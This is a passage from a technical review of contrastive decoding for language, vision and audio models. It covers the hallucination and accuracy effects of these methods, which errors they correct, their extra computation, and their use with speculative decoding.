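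They also measured the contrast's effect when the model wrongly said "yes". Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes", by an average of 3.32 in log-odds, compared with 3.60 for correct "yes" answers. They call the correction unrelated to hallucination, but that is too strong for self-introspective decoding, which pushed correct "yes" answers by 3.11 and wrong ones by only 1.61. Its correction therefore carried some information about the image, although pushing a wrong "yes" further towards "yes" can't correct it.

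For longer text, they had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

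Both contrastive methods include the same filter, so on Qwen2.5-VL the contrast undid most of the filter's benefit. Replacing the visual contrast with random numbers of similar size lowered LLaVA's error rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. The random numbers also did better than the filter alone, probably by luck, so differences of 2 points in this test mean little. *CONCOR* (2026), a newer benchmark for these methods, tests the filter's effect separately.

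### How much carries over to text

Sharper sampling and the filter are poor explanations for the gains on text, because neither can change what greedy decoding picks. When Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the average of the counterfactual and ordinary scores was 64.1 without the contrast, 67.4 with CAD and 70.6 with their two-reference method. In their sampled tests, a lower temperature reproduced almost none of the gain. For reasoning, O'Brien and Lewis found that the filter alone didn't improve majority voting, and the noisy reference in *LoopCD* helped much less than a real one.

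In text generation, the filter can even make results worse. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) used generated text as extra training data. Text from plain sampling gave an average relative gain of 2.96%, compared with 0.66% for text sampled with only the filter.

The shift towards one answer has an equivalent in text. NQ-Swap always counts the passage's answer as correct, so a push towards the passage always helps, just as a push towards "yes" helps a model that answers "no" too often. The same push can hurt on the test sets with ordinary and false passages, and CAD lost accuracy on both. But a fixed bonus can't replace the contrast on NQ-Swap, because the right answer differs for every question and the decoder has to get it from the passage. In one altered passage, for example, Paige O'Hara plays Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*. Llama-3.1-8B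 named the real actress with plain sampling and O'Hara with CAD. A fixed bonus could more easily imitate CAD's effect on tokens that recur across questions, such as the stop token or the "not" in "not provided".

Answer length explains some of the gain from CAD. Averaged over six models and both kinds of passage, CAD's gain was 2.9 points with F1, which rewards shorter answers, and 1.9 with exact match. The gain from Lee and colleagues' two-reference method was 4.0 points with F1 and 3.8 with exact match. On ordinary passages, their method shortened Mistral-7B's answers from 10.4 tokens to 7.5 and left the other five models' answers at about 4.7.

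ConFiQA, a benchmark not used to choose the methods' coefficients, provides a check for overtuning. With the coefficients unchanged, the two-reference method gained 7.1 points on it and CAD gained 3.5. ConFiQA's passages are also counterfactual, so this shows that the settings work on new questions of the same kind. Overtuning is harder to rule out for competition mathematics, where the tests are tiny and CCD gained more on the test used to tune it than it did on average elsewhere.

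### Which errors the contrast corrects

Even a real gain may come from correcting only one kind of error. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (March 2026), Lin, Huang and colleagues tested three models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. The two most effective methods subtracted predictions made without the audio or with noise added to it. The baseline was greedy decoding, so sharper sampling can't explain the results.

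The same method affected two models very differently. On a test of recognising animals, emotions, gender and languages, removing the audio from the reference raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 69.6% to 82.7%, but raised Audio Flamingo 3's only from 74.2% to 76.8%. On a broader test, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 75.0% to 73.9%.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers into four types. On Qwen2.5-Omni, its labels agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. They then counted how many errors of each type the contrast corrected in that model, averaging over the two references:

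| Error with greedy decoding | Corrected |
|---|---|
| claims that there is no audio | 41.2% |
| guesses or declines to answer | 34.2% |
| gives reasons for a wrong answer | 22.8% |
| asserts a wrong answer without reasons | 19.1% |

The first two types made up 66% of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors, but each was under 5% of the errors in the other two models. Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were bare assertions, and the contrast corrected 17.6% of them.

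Lin and colleagues trace the difference to the first word. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni's most likely openings include "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtracting that prediction makes hesitant openings less likely. When the contrast changed the first token of a false claim that there was no audio, the final answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the first token stayed the same. For errors that included reasons, accuracy was almost the same whether the first token changed or not (23.6% and 22.6%).

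The contrast therefore seems to work partly by stopping the model from refusing. Some of the corrections must also be luck, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. A fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry" would be the audio equivalent of the forced "yes" and would not need a second pass.

The contrast kept 91% to 94% of the answers that were already right, but strong models have so many right answers that even a small loss rate can cancel the gain. If Audio Flamingo 3 starts at 75% accuracy, correcting 17.6% of its errors adds 4.4 points, and losing 6.2% of its right answers removes 4.7. Its accuracy barely changes, although about 9% of its answers have switched between right and wrong. CAD has the same problem with text. On ordinary passages, Lee and colleagues found that it corrected 15.0% of wrong answers and made 7.1% of right ones wrong, so it lowers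 accuracy once a model gets more than about 68% right.

### The cost of a second pass

A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, so using the same model for the reference doubles the arithmetic for each generated token. A small amateur adds much less. O'Brien and Lewis's 1.5B amateur added 1.5/65.2, or 2.3%, to the arithmetic of their 65B expert. The solutions were also slightly longer with contrastive decoding, which brought the total increase to 3.25%.

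A second context also needs its own key-value cache, because removing or changing a passage changes the cached keys and values for all the text after it.

How much computation CAD adds depends on the lengths of the passage and the answer. Suppose the passage has 1,000 tokens, the question 20 and the answer 10. The full-context pass processes 1,030 tokens and the reference pass only 30, which adds about 3%. With a 1,000-token answer, the reference pass adds about 50%. Using a swapped passage as the reference adds more, because the model has to read that passage too. Lee and colleagues' two-reference method uses three prompts of similar length, and it took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling on Qwen3-8B, even with all three run as one batch.

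Skipping the reference pass at confident tokens can reduce computation, but adjusting α at each token doesn't if the rule needs both predictions to set α, as AdaCAD's does. Minimal Test-Time Intervention adds its two words to the end of the existing text, so it can reuse the main cache and needs an extra pass only at uncertain tokens, which were about 2% of tokens in one test on Qwen3-8B. CCD can't reuse the main cache because it masks a copy of the text, so it needs a second cache of the same size, although Tang and colleagues call the overhead minimal.

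In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues decide whether to use contrastive decoding once for the whole answer. The model first answers normally, and the decoder keeps the answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it uses contrastive decoding. This saves computation and protects right answers that the passage supports, but it also keeps some wrong ones. The passage about US Olympic hockey, for example, contains both 1960 and 1980, so either year could pass.

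### Using the amateur to save time

With a separate amateur, contrastive decoding can even run faster than the expert alone. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, use the same small model as the drafter and the amateur:

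1. The amateur drafts four tokens, and the decoder keeps its predictions.
2. The expert processes all four in one pass.
3. The decoder combines the two models' predictions at each position using the contrastive rule.
4. It accepts each drafted token with a probability equal to its contrastive probability divided by its amateur probability, or 1 if the ratio is higher. A token with 0.4 under the contrast and 0.5 under the amateur has an 80% chance.
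5. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the contrast favours more than the amateur does, and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts all four, it adds a fifth token from the contrastive distribution, which takes one more amateur pass.

The resulting text follows the same probabilities as ordinary contrastive decoding. If the decoder accepts a share λ of the drafted tokens, drafts γ at a time, and an amateur pass takes c times as long as an expert pass, the expected speed-up over the expert alone is

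(1 − λ^(γ+1)) / [(1 − λ)(1 + cγ + cλ^γ)]

Yuan, Lu and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 3.32 times on GSM8K, assuming c = 0.05. That speed-up corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 90%. Their models had 7 and 70 billion parameters, so c = 0.1 may be more realistic, which would reduce the speed-up to about 2.8 times. They didn't measure the speed-up on real hardware, and they warn that switching between the models could make generation slower.

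The amateur's two uses, drafting tokens and providing the contrast, also conflict. Drafting works best when the amateur agrees with the contrastive prediction, but then there is little for the contrast to correct. On GSM8K, contrastive decoding raised the expert's score only from 64.2% to 64.9%.

### Other ways to spend the compute

Majority voting is the obvious alternative for problems with a short final answer. Running a small amateur model takes far less compute than generating even one extra solution, and in O'Brien and Lewis's tests, contrasting with the amateur also improved majority voting. Using the same model as the reference is harder to justify, because a method with three full passes should have to beat a vote over three ordinary answers. Tang and colleagues compared methods using a single solution from each, even though CCD processes each token twice.

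For questions about a passage, a stricter instruction adds only a few prompt tokens. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it produced about two fifths of the two-reference method's gain on NQ-Swap and a fifth on FaithEval. Adding contrastive decoding to the stricter instruction gained another 6.5 points on NQ-Swap and 7.3 on FaithEval, so it makes sense to improve the prompt first and then check whether the remaining gain justifies tripling the generation time.

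### Access to the scores

Contrastive decoding needs the next-token scores from both passes at every step, and it must add the chosen token to both contexts. An interface that returns only text can't support this. A list of the few most likely tokens often isn't enough either, because the token a passage makes most likely may be far down the list from the reference pass. Anyone who runs an open model can read all the scores, but a separate amateur model must share its vocabulary. O'Brien and Lewis never released the weights of their 1.5B amateur, so other researchers can't exactly repeat most of their experiments.
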